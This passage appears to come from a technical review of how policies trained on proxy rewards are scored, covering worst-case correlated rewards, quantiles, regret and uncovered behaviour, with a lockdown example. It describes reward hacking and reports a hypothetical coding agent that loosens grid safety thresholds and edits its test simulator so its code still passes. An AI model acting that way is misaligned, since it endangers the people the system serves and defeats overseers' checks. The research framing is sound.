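The most likely source is the estimate of $Q$. A feature that is always zero under the reference policy gives $Q$ a row of zeros, so $Q$ can't be inverted. Liu and colleagues recognise that whitening requires an invertible $Q$, and they report that their matrices were invertible. But their list of Pandemic features in that passage omits political cost and includes only infections, stage and smoothness.

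The training procedure estimates $Q$ by reweighting samples from the trained policy, rather than calculating it directly from the reference policy's behaviour. The weights come from a discriminator's estimate of how common each pair is under the reference policy. The correct factor for a total closure is zero, but the discriminator's estimate is the exponential of a finite number, which is always above zero. Political cost therefore appears to have a little variance under the reference policy, which is enough to limit its weight.

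If the evaluation used the same procedure, the size of the network's error determines the score. The table applies this to Policy C.

| Apparent frequency of closures under the reference policy | Largest weight on political cost | Worst case for C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 10,000 | about 80 | about −0.43 |
| 1 day in 1,000,000 | about 800 | about −7.6 |
| Never | unlimited | minus infinity |

The score gets worse as the discriminator gets closer to the truth. The same figures apply if the reference policy really does close everything that rarely. C's score then depends heavily on how often past governments tried a closure, which isn't evidence of how much closures matter.

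ORPO\* and Max-Min never incur political cost, so their samples give $Q$ a row of zeros even when the discriminator is imperfect. Their published weights on the other three features are the same in both versions of the score, as they would be if the software had dropped political cost from the calculation.

Liu and colleagues run into a related problem with long feature lists. A common way to save computation is to discard the directions in which the features vary least, but they warn that this could severely distort the worst reward. The worst reward can have its largest weights in those directions, so a test that discards them understates the danger. Keeping them, however, makes the score depend on variances too small to estimate well.

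### Limiting the weights

The simplest fix is to limit the weights themselves, as apprenticeship learning already does. Under Syed and Schapire's condition, C's worst-case gain is −0.01, a small loss because C rarely closes everything. The limit only makes sense if the features are on comparable scales, because multiplying the values for political cost by ten would make the same weight count ten times as much.

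An evaluator could keep the correlation condition and add a limit, based on expert judgment, on how much each unseen feature can matter. Experts might agree, for instance, that political cost can't matter more than twice as much as infections. This judgment has to come from outside the reference policy's record, because governments that never closed everything provide no evidence of how bad a full closure would be. Even a perfect measurement of $r$ wouldn't reveal the danger, since a feature that never varies in that record can't lower the correlation.

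It may be easier to report a break-even weight, which is the largest weight on the unseen feature at which the policy still matches the reference policy. For C it is 36. In Pandemic, with the other three weights fixed at their proxy values, the break-even weight calculated from the raw returns is about 6.3 for ORPO and about 15 for Linear Max-Min. The Linear Max-Min figure becomes 19 if the misprint in its true return is in the raw value. Max-Min and ORPO\* have no break-even weight. A reader who disagrees with the simulator's weight of 10 can compare these figures with another weight.

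The evaluator could also measure the variance on a broader record. If it included governments that did close everything, and closures made up a tenth of the days, the weight on political cost in the example could be at most about 3, and C would pass comfortably. The designer would then have to show that the assumed correlation between the proxy and the true reward also holds on the broader record.

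*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) limits the weights with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any evidence. In its best-known example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The training map has no lava, so the reward doesn't properly account for it. The robot then has to operate on a map where lava lies across the shortest route. The lava feature never varies in training, just as total closure never occurs under the reference policy.

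The method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted on the training map. That evidence doesn't bear on the weight on lava, so the weight stays as uncertain as it was under the prior. A cautious planner that accounts for bad but plausible weights goes around the lava. Its worst case is finite because the weights are bounded, either by the prior or by the limited sample drawn from it.

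*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) points out that the method also assumes the written reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour in the environment the designer wrote it for. The lockdown proxy violates this assumption, since unrestrained training on it produces terrible results in the same simulator.

### What theory predicts about omitted features

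Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied omissions that do damage even when the environment stays the same, whereas the lava robot's omission matters only on a new map. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and the proxy covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving the attributes in the proxy eventually requires giving up others. If an optimiser improves the proxy indefinitely, it drives the omitted attributes towards their lowest possible values, and they give conditions under which people's overall utility falls without limit.

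The trained lockdown policies show how much the model's prediction depends on these assumptions. Linear Max-Min traded political cost for gains on the proxy, as predicted, but Max-Min and ORPO\* made smaller gains without that trade. Their penalties discouraged moving far from the reference policy, so they were not forced to make the trade.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe for a very capable optimiser. They place a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between two levels of performance. The higher one is what a policy achieves if its designer chooses it without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. The lower one is what results from skilfully optimising a reward that has nothing to do with the true one. For the proxy to keep performance above the threshold,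 the number of bits it contains about the true reward must be at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\;\text{KL}\big(V^\dagger\,\|\,\varepsilon\big).$$

The KL term compares two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the lower level of performance plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable optimiser could bring it about, and $p$ is the highest of these chances. When $p$ is small, the proxy has to identify many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

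The result assumes that the optimiser knows its environment and finds the best policy for the proxy. It also assumes that the true reward of one outcome provides no information about the reward of any other, and that rewards are unrelated to what is attainable. A second theorem allows known groups of outcomes to share a reward, but the groups must still be independent of one another.

The bound may be easy or hard to meet, depending on its parameters. With a threshold of 0.5, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 and a $p$ of one in a million, it is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and a safe proxy might need millions or billions of them.

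A reward built from a few named features completely violates the independence assumption. Four weights of ten bits each total only 40 bits but determine the reward of every possible outcome. The theorem is therefore not an objection to the linear family if the list of features is complete.

Marklund and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the list will be complete. They imagine a coding agent that manages the software for an energy grid, with a proxy reward based on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and it modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer can add features that penalise these tricks once someone has noticed them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

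A more hopeful theorem shows that, under mild conditions, there is a proxy with arbitrarily little information that still improves on the uninformed policy, provided that optimisation stays close enough to that policy. This supports penalties for moving away from known behaviour, though the theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, not how a designer could find it.

### Finding a feature that nobody listed

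Listing features can be hard even when the candidates are already recorded. The glucose simulator tracks many measures of a patient's health, but Liu and colleagues couldn't choose a sensible combination without medical expertise, which is partly why they left Glucose out of the linear comparison. They add that an arbitrary choice could produce a proxy with little or no correlation with what matters.

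Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer a way to detect an omission without naming it first. They keep the designer's proxy reward and add a learned correction to it. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward, show people its runs next to runs from a reference policy, and ask which they prefer. A neural network then learns a correction that makes the reward agree with the answers.

The method keeps the correction close to zero if the proxy already ranks a pair of runs correctly. If the ranking is wrong, the method tends to lower the reward of the rejected run instead of raising the other one. In the lockdown task, people might reject a run with severe restrictions and hardly any infections. The correction would then lower the reward for such days, even if nobody had thought of political cost. An evaluator could look at the days with the largest negative corrections, work out what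 they have in common and add it to the list of named features.

The method did at least as well as the alternatives on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks. Its theoretical guarantee covers only a variant of the method in small, discrete environments, and it assumes that the true return of a run is a weighted sum of known features. An unseen feature breaks that assumption. In the experiments, a formula generated the preferences from the true reward, so the simulated raters always took the missing feature into account. Human raters who hadn't thought of political cost might prefer the run with fewer infections.

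## The view that plausible rewards should be averaged, cut at a quantile or judged by regret

A worst-case score depends on a single reward. If a family contains a thousand weightings of infections, political cost and the other features, a policy can fail because of one that hardly anybody would defend, despite doing very well under the other 999.

An evaluator can instead use more of the plausible rewards by averaging the policy's returns under them, reporting a low quantile of those returns, or measuring the policy's regret under each reward. These criteria can rank policies differently even with only three policies and two equally likely rewards.

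| Policy | Return under first reward | Return under second reward | Lowest return | Average return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 9 |
| Bold | 10 | −4 | −4 | **3** | 5 |
| Middle | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.75 | **4.5** |

A policy's regret under each reward is its shortfall from the best available return, which is 10 under the first reward and 1 under the second. Each policy ranks first on one criterion. The cautious policy has the highest minimum return, but compared with the middle policy, its return is 4.5 lower under the first reward and 1 higher under the second.

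The trained lockdown policies show a similar conflict. Suppose an official accepts the simulator's other weights but thinks the weight on political cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. The official can use the raw returns that Liu and colleagues report to calculate each policy's gain over the reference policy at any weight in that range.

| Policy | Average gain | Lowest gain | Share of weights at which it beats the reference | Largest regret |
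|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | −0.83 | −3.06 | 31% | 4.68 |
| ORPO\* | 0.95 | 0.95 | 100% | 5.13 |
| Max-Min | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 5.08 |
| Linear Max-Min | 2.11 | −1.86 | 77% | 2.86 |

Max-Min has the best minimum, while Linear Max-Min has the best average and the smallest regret. Correcting the probable misprint in Linear Max-Min's true return would not change these rankings. An official who can't accept any risk of doing worse than past governments has a reason to prefer Max-Min, and one who would accept that risk for a larger expected gain has a reason to prefer Linear Max-Min.

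### What an average can detect

Averaging requires a probability for each reward, and the ranking of the policies can depend on those probabilities. In the two-reward example, the bold policy has the best average only if the first reward's probability is above about 0.47. The cautious policy is best below 0.18, and the middle policy is best in between.

Averaging can also hide the problem the evaluator is looking for. Rewards in the correlated reward set differ only in the part that is unrelated to the proxy. If that part is as likely to help a policy as to hurt it, its effect averages to zero, and the average ranks policies as the proxy does. In the four-day example, Policy B, which relied on strict rules, scored between −0.32 and 1.04. The midpoint is 0.36, the same as Policy A's score.

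An average is more informative if the weights in the family tend to have the same sign. For instance, if every weight on political cost is zero or positive, political damage can only lower a policy's average.

Liu and colleagues ran a test of this kind in Traffic and Pandemic. They built the family of plausible rewards from the true reward's features, including those missing from training. They drew each feature's weight uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and kept 1,000 weightings that had a given correlation with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. They calculated the mean and spread of each policy's returns over those rewards, and repeated this at several correlation levels without retraining the policies.

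Max-Min had the highest average and the lowest spread over a wide range of correlation levels in both environments. Linear Max-Min did best around 0.3 in Traffic and from about 0.7 to 0.9 in Pandemic. ORPO\* had a lower spread than ORPO in both environments. Its average was higher than ORPO's at nearly all levels in Pandemic, but only around 0.7 and 0.9 in Traffic. As the correlation level fell, the averages moved closer together and the spreads grew.

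The reference policy had the lowest average at every level in both environments. On the linear worst case with the same features, it did better than all four trained policies, because it scores 0 by definition and their scores were all negative. So whether the reference policy looks like the best or the worst of the five depends on whether we use the minimum or the average.

### How the random weights affect the result

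When rewards are weighted sums of features, a policy's average return over 1,000 rewards equals its return on one reward with the average weights. In the lockdown table above, the average gain is the gain at a weight of 10, the simulator's own value. Averaging over such rewards is therefore open to the same objection as using a single hidden reward, because someone has to choose the weights or the distribution they come from.

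Drawing every weight between 0 and 1 is a strange choice for Pandemic. The true reward gives the preference for lower stages a hundredth of the weight on infections, and smoothness a thousandth. Only about one random draw in 300,000 gives those two features such small weights relative to infections. The correlation requirement changes these odds, but it doesn't affect the weight of a feature that never varies under the reference policy. Political cost seems to be such a feature, and its weight averages about 0.5 at every correlation level. The upper limit of 1 keeps the scores finite, but nothing about lockdowns suggests that particular limit.

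The test also leaves the rewards in their original scale, unlike the worst-case scores, because Liu and colleagues wanted the variation to resemble that of the original true reward. A reward with weights of 0.9 on two features therefore counts nine times as much in the average as one with weights of 0.1 on both, even though the two express the same preferences and have the same correlation with the proxy. Features recorded in large units dominate the average in the same way.

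The scale also makes the spread hard to interpret. Suppose a policy is penalised only for infections and has a feature average of −2. As the weight on infections goes from 0 to 1, its return goes from 0 to −2. A policy with half the infections has half the spread as well as a better average, so the lower spread isn't separate evidence of robustness. The reference policy's large spread in Pandemic, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of fragility, could simply reflect more infections. Normalising each reward and subtracting the reference policy's return before calculating the spread would make the result clearer.

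In Tomato, which has no convenient list of features, they used a cruder version. They recorded 1,000 runs of the reference policy and added random noise to the proxy reward of each state-action pair in those runs. The noise had a mean of zero and a variance drawn between 0.001 and 1. They kept 20 noisy copies that met the correlation requirement and used the unaltered proxy for pairs outside the recorded runs. Max-Min had the highest average at every level, followed by ORPO, ORPO\* and the reference policy.

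That result is weak evidence. Noise that averages zero should largely cancel out over many copies, leaving roughly the proxy return. The four policies rank in the same order on the proxy return, except that ORPO is ahead of Max-Min, by 6.83 to 4.68. With only 20 copies, chance could explain that difference in order. Liu and colleagues call the procedure neither optimal nor efficient, and say that sampling whole reward functions under a correlation requirement remains an open problem.

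### A quantile of the plausible losses

Evidence about what people want can replace the arbitrary random draw. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with recorded decisions by a demonstrator, such as a careful driver. They calculate a *posterior*, a probability distribution over rewards that takes the record into account. Their model assumes that the demonstrator usually picks good actions:

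$$P(a\mid s,R)\ \propto\ e^{\,c\,Q_R(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q_R(s,a)$ is the best return available under reward $R$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $c$ measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. A reward becomes more probable if the recorded actions would be sensible choices under it.

To evaluate a policy, they sample many rewards from the posterior, each a weighted sum of given features whose absolute weights add up to one. For each sample they find the best policy and calculate the evaluated policy's regret, which they call policy loss. They sort the losses and report a high quantile, plus a margin for sampling error. For 95% confidence in the 95% quantile, with 1,000 samples, the formula takes the 961st loss instead of the 950th. (The formula treats the samples as independent. Their sampling method produces each reward by altering the previous one, so the real margin should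 be somewhat wider.)

Their driving experiment is the best concrete case against a plain minimum. A simulated car had to pass slower traffic on a three-lane highway. The rewards could depend on collisions and on the car's lane, with off-road driving on each side counted as an extra lane. The only evidence was 100 consecutive decisions by a driver who changed lanes at random but avoided collisions and stayed on the road. They scored three hand-made policies and averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

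| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on loss | 95% quantile bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last, behind one that hits cars on purpose. It puts all the weight on the feature where a policy differs most from the demonstration, which for the safe policy is time spent in the right lane. A reward that depends only on avoiding the right lane is a poor explanation of a driver who used every lane and never hit anyone. The quantile bound gives such rewards little probability, so it ranks the policies correctly.

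It can also give a useful bound from very few demonstrations. On 200 random navigation tasks with one demonstration each, the 95% bound averaged 0.94 and was at least as large as the true loss 98% of the time. An older guarantee by Syed and Schapire gave a bound of 142.59 and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

### Averaging over the worst tail

A quantile does not depend on how bad the returns below it are. Suppose a lockdown policy returns 2 under 96 of 100 equally likely rewards and −100 under the other four. Its 5% quantile is 2, and would still be 2 if the four bad returns were −1,000,000. The average return under the worst five rewards does reflect the four bad returns, and is −79.6 when they are −100.

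*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) combines this tail average, known as conditional value at risk, with the ordinary average. In the notation of *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), the objective is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big],$$

where $\psi$ is a performance measure such as return, $\alpha$ sets how small the tail is, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 for someone who cares only about the tail to 1 for someone who cares only about the average.

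If the tail is the worse half of the cases in the two-reward example, the cautious policy is best for $\lambda$ below about 0.36, the middle policy between 0.36 and 0.94, and the bold one above that. An evaluator could publish these ranges and let officials decide how much risk to accept. The 2020 paper reports better overall performance than earlier methods that used only the minimum or only the average. In small environments with known dynamics, a linear program finds the best policy for this objective. The 2021 paper derives a training rule for larger environments.

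### What the posterior depends on

The demonstrator's reliability, $c$, plays much the same role here as the correlation level does in a worst-case score. Brown and Niekum tested a demonstrator who acted at random a fifth of the time. The bounds were still accurate with $c$ between 1 and 10, but at 50 they were often below the true loss because the method treated the random actions as deliberate. A lockdown evaluator would have to decide how reliably past governments pursued what people really wanted.

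In return, the method can learn from the absence of an event in the data. The collision feature was zero throughout the driving demonstration, so a correlation requirement would have put no limit on its weight, as it does for total closure. The method computes its posterior by comparing each recorded action with the ones the driver could have taken instead. If the driver keeps avoiding collisions, that is evidence that collisions are bad. Similarly, if governments could have closed everything and never did, that is evidence against total closure, unless they held back for some other reason, such as a legal limit on their powers.

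The average, the quantile and the tail average all ignore a feature that is missing from the list, because every sampled reward gives it a weight of zero. Without the collision feature, the driving rewards could differ only in how they value the lanes, and the policy that tries to hit cars could get a low bound as long as its choice of lanes looked reasonable. More demonstrations would narrow the posterior and make the evaluator more confident in a number that ignores collisions. A 95% bound accounts only for uncertainty about the weights of the listed features, and it assumes that the list is complete.

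### Regret and rare cases

As a formula, regret is

$$\text{Regret}(\pi,R)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',R)-J(\pi,R).$$

*Minimax regret*, which goes back to Savage in 1951, means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. It differs from judging by the worst case mainly on rewards under which no policy can do well. Such a reward can determine a policy's worst-case score, but it produces little regret because a different policy would hardly have done better.

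*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on uncertain situations instead of uncertain rewards. In one task, a simulated mouse gets a reward for finding cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a policy that always goes to the corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese, and the two differ only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

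They prove that if such mazes are rare enough, training to maximise the average return can end with the corner-seeking policy, because the loss in those mazes barely affects the average. But a policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible value gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best true return on any mixture of the mazes.

The experiments used this task and two others, one with cheese on a dish and one with keys and chests. Revealing mazes made up between 0.001% and 10% of the training mazes, with 0% and 100% as comparisons. With ordinary training on random mazes, policies pursued the right goal only once the share reached about 10% in two of the tasks and 1% in the third. The regret-based methods stored mazes with high estimated regret and trained on them more often. In the corner task, all of these methods succeeded when 1% of the mazes were revealing. The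 most flexible one, when given the exact best return for each maze, did well in all three tasks at every share tested above zero.

This is a good argument against relying on averages alone, because a reward that gives heavy weight to political cost could be just as rare among sampled rewards. The guarantee doesn't carry over to uncertain rewards, though, because a lockdown program can't see which reward is the true one. The mouse can see the maze, so one policy can be optimal in every maze and the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. In the two-reward example, even the best of the three policies has a maximum regret of 4.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar correction for policies that see only part of their situation. They also assume a reliable true reward in the revealing mazes, which someone with an incomplete proxy lacks.

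Regret also has the odd property that adding a policy can change which of the existing policies ranks best, even though their returns stay the same. In the example, a fourth policy with returns of −5 and 10 would have neither the best minimum nor the best average, and its largest regret would be 15. But it would raise the best available return under the second reward from 1 to 10, so the largest regrets of the other three would become 9 for cautious, 14 for bold and 10 for middle. The cautious policy would then replace the middle policy as the one with the smallest.

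### The price of knowing the best return

Calculating regret requires finding the best policy for every reward in the family, whereas a worst-case or average score needs only the policy under evaluation. Liu and colleagues report that training one ORPO policy in Pandemic took about 14 hours on a single graphics card. At that rate, finding the best policy for each of 1,000 weightings would take about 19 months. Liu and colleagues also suggest minimising regret over correlation levels, which would need one best policy per level. Brown and Niekum say that having to solve the task again for each sampled reward is one of the main drawbacks of their method.

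Regret can also be measured against the best policy found so far, which takes less compute but can badly understate it. In the lockdown table, Linear Max-Min has no regret at a political weight of 10, because it beats the other policies there. But the policy that Laidlaw and colleagues trained directly on that reward has a raw return 7.25 higher. When that policy is included, Linear Max-Min's regret at that weight is more than twice the maximum regret in the table.

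A policy trained on the true reward may not be the best one. In Tomato, ORPO did better than the policy trained on the true reward, so ORPO's regret measured against that policy would have been negative.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tested the regret-based methods with two versions of the best return for each maze. The first was the exact value, computed by a graph algorithm written for these tasks, standing in for a better estimator than is available in practice. The second was the highest return that training had ever reached in that maze, which represents what current methods can do. In the task with keys and chests, policies rarely achieved a high return by chance in the revealing mazes, so the second version underestimated regret there. With that estimate, the most flexible regret-based method did worse than ordinary training on random mazes.

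## Where the views part: behaviour the reference policy never shows

Calculating a worst case, an average or a regret requires a reward for every state-action pair that the policy visits. The assumed correlation with the proxy limits the reward on pairs that the reference policy also visits. Pairs that the reference policy never visits don't count towards the correlation, mean or variance, so nothing limits their rewards, and plus one million fits the evidence as well as minus one million.

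A longer record of the reference policy doesn't show the effects of behaviour that policy never produces. A city could add fifty years of past lockdowns to its data and still learn nothing about a total closure that no government had ever ordered. The dispute is about what to do when this evidence is missing. Someone who thinks a new policy shouldn't be trusted without evidence that it does well will count the unknown behaviour against it. But someone hoping for a better insulin schedule than any clinic has tried will object that this rules out real innovation from the start.

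The gap matters because policies trained on a proxy tend to end up in it. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the proxy alone, the policies usually found state-action pairs with high proxy reward and low true reward that the reference policy was very unlikely to reach. This is to be expected, because a designer checks a proxy against ordinary behaviour, so its largest remaining errors are mostly elsewhere, and training favours behaviour with high proxy reward even when that reward is a mistake. The guarantees behind both ORPO and Max-Min exclude this case because they apply only to policies that visit no uncovered pairs.

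### Four scoring rules

The example with different kinds of day shows how much the scoring rule matters. The reference policy and Policy A never close everything. Policy C closes everything on 1% of its days, and Policy D, which is new, does so every day. A total closure has a proxy reward of +1 because it keeps infections low. The table gives worst-case scores at a correlation level of 0.6.

| Rule for uncovered pairs | Policy A | Policy C | Policy D |
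|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | 0.36 | minus infinity | minus infinity |
| Exclusion | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Reward floor of −10 | 0.36 | 0.24 | −10 |
| Proxy reward | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1 |

Minus infinity is the literal worst case. It favours policies that stay entirely within the reference policy's range and ties all the others, so C scores no better than D. Liu and colleagues reject it for this reason, and because real tasks rarely allow unlimited losses. It can still separate some policies in Traffic, where Max-Min and Linear Max-Min have no detected uncovered pairs and would keep their finite scores, while ORPO and ORPO\* would drop to minus infinity. But in Tomato all three trained policies would tie.

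Exclusion leaves the uncovered pairs out of the sum and reports the uncovered occupancy beside the score. Because every reward in the correlated reward set averages zero under the reference policy, leaving a pair out has the same effect as giving it the reference policy's average reward. Policy D therefore scores 0, the same as an exact copy of the reference policy, and only its uncovered occupancy of 100%, in the next column, shows that something is wrong.

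Oddly, exclusion can also give a policy a higher score for doing something no past government did than for doing something governments did only rarely. C's worst case was about −7.6 when past governments closed everything on one day in a million. If no government ever did so, exclusion raises the score to 0.34.

A reward floor combines the two numbers that exclusion keeps apart. The evaluator decides on the lowest reward that any pair could plausibly have, $R_{\min}$, and gives it to every uncovered pair:

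$$\text{score}=\text{covered part}+R_{\min}\times\text{uncovered occupancy}.$$

The floor has to come from knowledge of the task. A reader who doubts it can instead calculate the break-even value, which is about −34 here. Policy C does better than the reference policy as long as a total closure is no worse than that.

The jump remains if the floor applies only to uncovered pairs, as in Liu and colleagues' formula. With a floor of −10, C scores 0.24 if total closure has never happened and −7.6 if it happened on one day in a million, because the reward for such a rare day can be as low as about −800. An evaluator who believes no day can be worse than −10 should impose that limit on covered pairs as well. The closed formula for the worst case then no longer holds in general, so a computer has to search for the minimum.

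The remaining option is to keep the proxy reward on uncovered pairs, as Liu and colleagues did in their Tomato test with noisy copies of the proxy. This rule needs no extra number, but it gives a policy full proxy reward where there is least reason to trust the proxy, and it ranks Policy D first with the highest possible score.

It probably did little harm in that test. Of the policies compared, ORPO spent the most time on uncovered pairs, at 0.025%, so even a proxy reward ten standard deviations above average on those pairs would have added only 0.0025 to its score. The same reward would add 1 to the score of a policy that spends a tenth of its time on uncovered pairs.

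### Leaving out pairs or leaving out whole runs

Liu and colleagues say in their main text that they exclude the trajectories (complete runs) in which a policy visits an uncovered pair, but in their appendix they remove only the pairs themselves. The two methods can give very different scores.

Suppose a lockdown program's runs last 100 days, and one run in ten includes a single day of total closure. Uncovered occupancy is then only 0.1%. Runs without a closure average a reward of 0.4 per day. In runs with a closure, the other 99 days average −3, because the program orders closures when an outbreak is already out of control. Ignoring discounting, the score is about 0.06 if we remove only the closure days and 0.4 if we remove every run that contains one.

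The difference comes from 99 days of ordinary, covered behaviour, for which the evaluator has evidence. An evaluator who discards those days can't see the circumstances in which the program resorts to something new. The error could go the other way if the program closed everything only when things were going well.

Removing runs can also leave very little to score. In the wider search in Traffic, one ORPO policy had an uncovered occupancy of 0.55%. If a run lasted 300 steps, it would contain 1.7 uncovered steps on average, and every run might contain at least one. For a chatbot, it makes no difference whether runs are removed or pairs are excluded, because a run consists of a single prompt and answer. The notes to the Tomato results refer to excluding pairs, so the scores below probably use the appendix's version.

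### How low the floor must be in Tomato

Liu and colleagues write out the score with a floor only for the Tomato environment, and they leave the floor, $R_{\min}$, as an unknown. ORPO has a covered score of −1.51 and an uncovered occupancy of 0.00025. ORPO\* has −1.09 and 0.0000309, and Max-Min has −1.37 and 0.0000101. The table substitutes some values for $R_{\min}$, in normalised units.

| Reward floor | ORPO | ORPO\* | Max-Min |
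|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as exclusion) | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| −12 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| −1,000 | −1.76 | −1.12 | −1.38 |
| −13,500 | −4.89 | −1.51 | −1.51 |
| −100,000 | −26.51 | −4.18 | −2.38 |

Liu and colleagues argue that Max-Min is more robust under varying assumptions about the floor because it has the lowest uncovered occupancy. This holds against ORPO, which Max-Min beats at every floor in the table. Compared with ORPO\*, Max-Min is more robust only in the sense that its score changes more slowly as the floor drops. ORPO\* starts 0.28 ahead and its uncovered occupancy is 0.0000208 higher, so Max-Min overtakes it only if the floor is below about −13,500 (0.28 divided by 0.0000208). The paper doesn't report this threshold.

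The threshold is imprecise because both differences vary between training runs. Shifting each difference up or down by one standard deviation gives thresholds from about −5,800 to −29,000.

None of these values is plausible for this task. The true reward counts watered tomatoes, so it can't fall below zero. The reference policy's raw true return is 5.96, and one normalised unit is about 0.5, so a reward of zero is about −12 in normalised units. With the much smaller standard deviation listed for the proxy, 0.05, it would be about −120, still less than a hundredth of the way to the threshold. With either conversion, ORPO\* has the better score, and uncovered pairs hardly affect it.

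A floor could also affect the choice of 0.4 as the correlation level in Tomato. The Max-Min policy trained at 0.2 has a worst-case score 0.65 higher than the one trained at 0.4, but its uncovered occupancy is 0.00218, about 200 times as large. The policy trained at 0.4 scores higher if the floor is below about −300, which is less extreme than −13,500 but still much worse than a garden with no watered tomatoes. The published scores use each policy's own training level, and scoring both at 0.4 would probably make the required floor lower.

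### Pairs that only look uncovered

Tomato may not have any uncovered pairs. The reference policy takes a random action 10% of the time, so it can take any action in any state it reaches. Through a long enough series of random actions, it can reach any state that another policy can reach from the same starting point. Some pairs must be extremely rare under this policy, but their occupancy isn't zero.

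Liu and colleagues count a pair as unseen if it appears in none of 1,000 sampled runs. A pair that occurs in one run per thousand has a 37% chance of being missed, so the reported uncovered occupancy depends partly on how many runs they recorded. Simulating the reference policy for longer would shorten the list of unseen pairs and take little extra compute.

If a pair is only rare, the correlated reward set provides its own floor. When the proxy reward on the pair is average and the reference policy's occupancy of it is a small number $p$, the lowest reward the set allows is roughly

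$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-r^2}{p}}.$$

At the correlation level of 0.4 used in Tomato, this is about −920 for a pair that the reference policy visits once in a million steps. It reaches −13,500 for a pair visited about once in 216 million steps. A pair that requires several unlikely random moves in a row could easily be that rare. The mathematical set therefore allows Max-Min to win, and this is ruled out only because the number of watered tomatoes can't be negative.

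The opposite mistake seems likely in Pandemic, where Liu and colleagues detected no uncovered pairs. The reference policy apparently never incurs political cost, so any day on which ORPO does incur it should count as uncovered.

### Off-policy evaluation without overlap

The same gap arises in *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of what happened under one policy to predict how another would do. For example, a news site might use clicks collected under its old rule for choosing articles to estimate the click rate of a new rule. One common method reweights the old records by how often the new rule would make each choice relative to the old one. Another fits a model that predicts the outcome of any choice. If the old rule never showed certain articles to certain readers, the reweighting needs infinite weights, and the model has to extrapolate to cases unlike any in its training data.

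Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, studied bandits, which are tasks where each decision stands alone, and examined three ways to handle actions the reference policy never takes. An evaluator can restrict the actions, which for a lockdown program would mean banning total closure. The evaluator can also estimate the reward of a closure by extrapolating from the rewards of other days, or restrict the set of policies under consideration. The paper found restricting the policies particularly effective because it controls the risk explicitly, performs well in learning and is easy to implement.

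A lockdown evaluator could do something similar by rejecting any policy whose uncovered occupancy exceeds a limit. The evaluator then wouldn't have to assign a reward to total closure, but the limit would be hard to choose because occupancy alone doesn't show how harmful the uncovered behaviour is. A policy that spends 1% of days on something new but harmless may be acceptable, while one that spends even 0.01% of days on a catastrophe is not.

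### Reporting an interval

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, propose reporting the range of values that the evidence allows. They split the new policy's return into a part from covered cases, which can be estimated from the records, and a part from uncovered cases, which can't. The simplest assumption is that every outcome lies between two known limits. Giving all uncovered cases the lower limit, then the upper, produces the two ends of the range, known as Manski bounds. The lower bound is the same as a score with a reward floor.

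Suppose people rate days under past governments from 0 to 10, and the average rating is 6.4. A new program spends 98% of its time on covered days, which average 6.5, and 2% on total closure. The covered days contribute 6.37, so the interval is

$$[\,6.37+0.02\times 0,\;\; 6.37+0.02\times 10\,]=[\,6.37,\ 6.57\,].$$

Since the past average of 6.4 is inside the interval, the evidence doesn't show whether the program is an improvement.

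Assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes narrows the interval. Khan and colleagues suppose that the expected outcome changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between two cases. Every covered case then limits how bad an uncovered one can be, and the lowest possible value for an uncovered case $x$ is

$$\max_{x'\ \text{covered}}\big(\hat\mu(x')-L\,d(x,x')\big),$$

where $\hat\mu(x')$ is the estimated outcome of the covered case and $d$ is the distance. They prove that uncovered cases never tighten one another's limits, so a computer can apply this formula to each case separately without solving a large optimisation problem.

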